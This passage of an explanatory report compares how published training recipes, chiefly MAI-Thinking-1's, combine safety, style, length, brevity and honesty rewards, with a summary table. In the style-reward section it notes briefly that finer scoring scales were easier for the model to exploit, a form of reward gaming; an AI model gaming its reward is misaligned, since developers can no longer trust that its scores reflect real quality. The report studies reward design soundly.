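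Style rewards are similarly gated and apply only after a response has passed the safety and instruction checks. The style judges give 0, 1 or 2 points, because finer scales were easier for the model to exploit.

The reward in this stage also depends on length, but it targets a range. Microsoft AI found that AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so it worked out in advance which lengths were normal for each kind of prompt and penalised responses that were much shorter or much longer. Unlike a plain brevity reward, this penalty gives the model no incentive to keep shortening a response that is already within the range. The company reports that response length stayed stable during training.

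Yuan and colleagues cite MAI-Thinking-1 as an example of gating. Microsoft AI's recipe does use gating for safety and style, but it uses a weighted sum to balance correctness and brevity, the trade-off that Yuan and colleagues study in their maths experiments.

### Protecting the task with training data

Microsoft AI merged the three specialists by training one model on their outputs, then ran a final, shorter round of reinforcement learning based on the helpfulness and safety recipe. During this round, performance on complex reasoning slowly declined unless the company kept some science and programming problems in the training data and allowed responses of up to 128,000 tokens. This is the report's clearest account of secondary goals reducing task success. No gate or priority rule within a group could have prevented the decline, because those rules compare responses to the same prompt, and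 a model can lose a skill that none of the prompts require.

Microsoft AI rewarded its tool-using specialist model for avoiding duplicate calls and for running calls in parallel where possible, but gives no formula for combining these rewards with task success. Adding training tasks that offered tools but did not need them also helped reduce unnecessary calls. On these tasks, a correct answer without any calls earns the full task reward, so the model can learn that tools are optional.

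Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers a family of open models with between 2.3 billion and 31 billion parameters. Its section on instruction tuning describes the method as similar to Gemma 3's and gives details only about the data, with no reward formula. According to the report, adding examples of hedging, refusing and attributing claims to the supplied text improved factual accuracy without lowering other scores.

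### How the recipes compare

The table classifies each recipe by its rule and names whoever describes that rule.

| Model and stage | Rule | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | Gated sum | Leng and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | Weighted sum | Yuan and colleagues |
| MAI-Thinking-1, reasoning | Weighted sum, length coefficient reduced to zero | Microsoft AI |
| MAI-Thinking-1, instruction following | Strict priority within a group | Microsoft AI |
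| MAI-Thinking-1, safety | Gate, then weighted sum | Microsoft AI |
| MAI-Thinking-1, tool use | Not stated | Microsoft AI |
| Gemma 4 | Not stated | Google DeepMind |

MAI-Thinking-1 is a documented case of lexicographic priority in a released model, although the priority applies to groups of responses rather than whole policies. A search found no released model trained with a learned Lagrange multiplier, but it did not cover the newest reports on the Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and MiMo models, so it is only weak evidence that developers avoid multipliers.

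Even a detailed report leaves out much of what a designer would want to know. Microsoft AI doesn't say how many coefficients it tried before choosing 0.25, or whether 0.5 ruined a training run. It also doesn't publish the values in its honesty reward, which is highest for confident correct answers, zero for declining to answer, and lowest for confident errors. If the reward for a confident correct answer and the penalty for a confident error are both 1, answering confidently has a higher expected reward than declining when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. If the penalty is 3, that threshold rises to 75%.

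MAI-Thinking-1 solved 97.0% of the problems in the 2025 AIME competition, but that result also depends on 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text and more than five million science and maths problems. Without a second run that differs only in the reward, nobody can tell from this score how much the length penalty helped or hurt.

Many leading developers publish no reward formula, so the known recipes may not be typical. The published ones show that weighted sums, gates and a form of strict priority are practical at large scale, but not that any of these works better than a learned multiplier. A developer might choose a fixed coefficient even if a multiplier gave slightly better results, because a fixed coefficient is simpler to run than a multiplier with a threshold and a step size. Microsoft AI names simplicity as one of its design principles.
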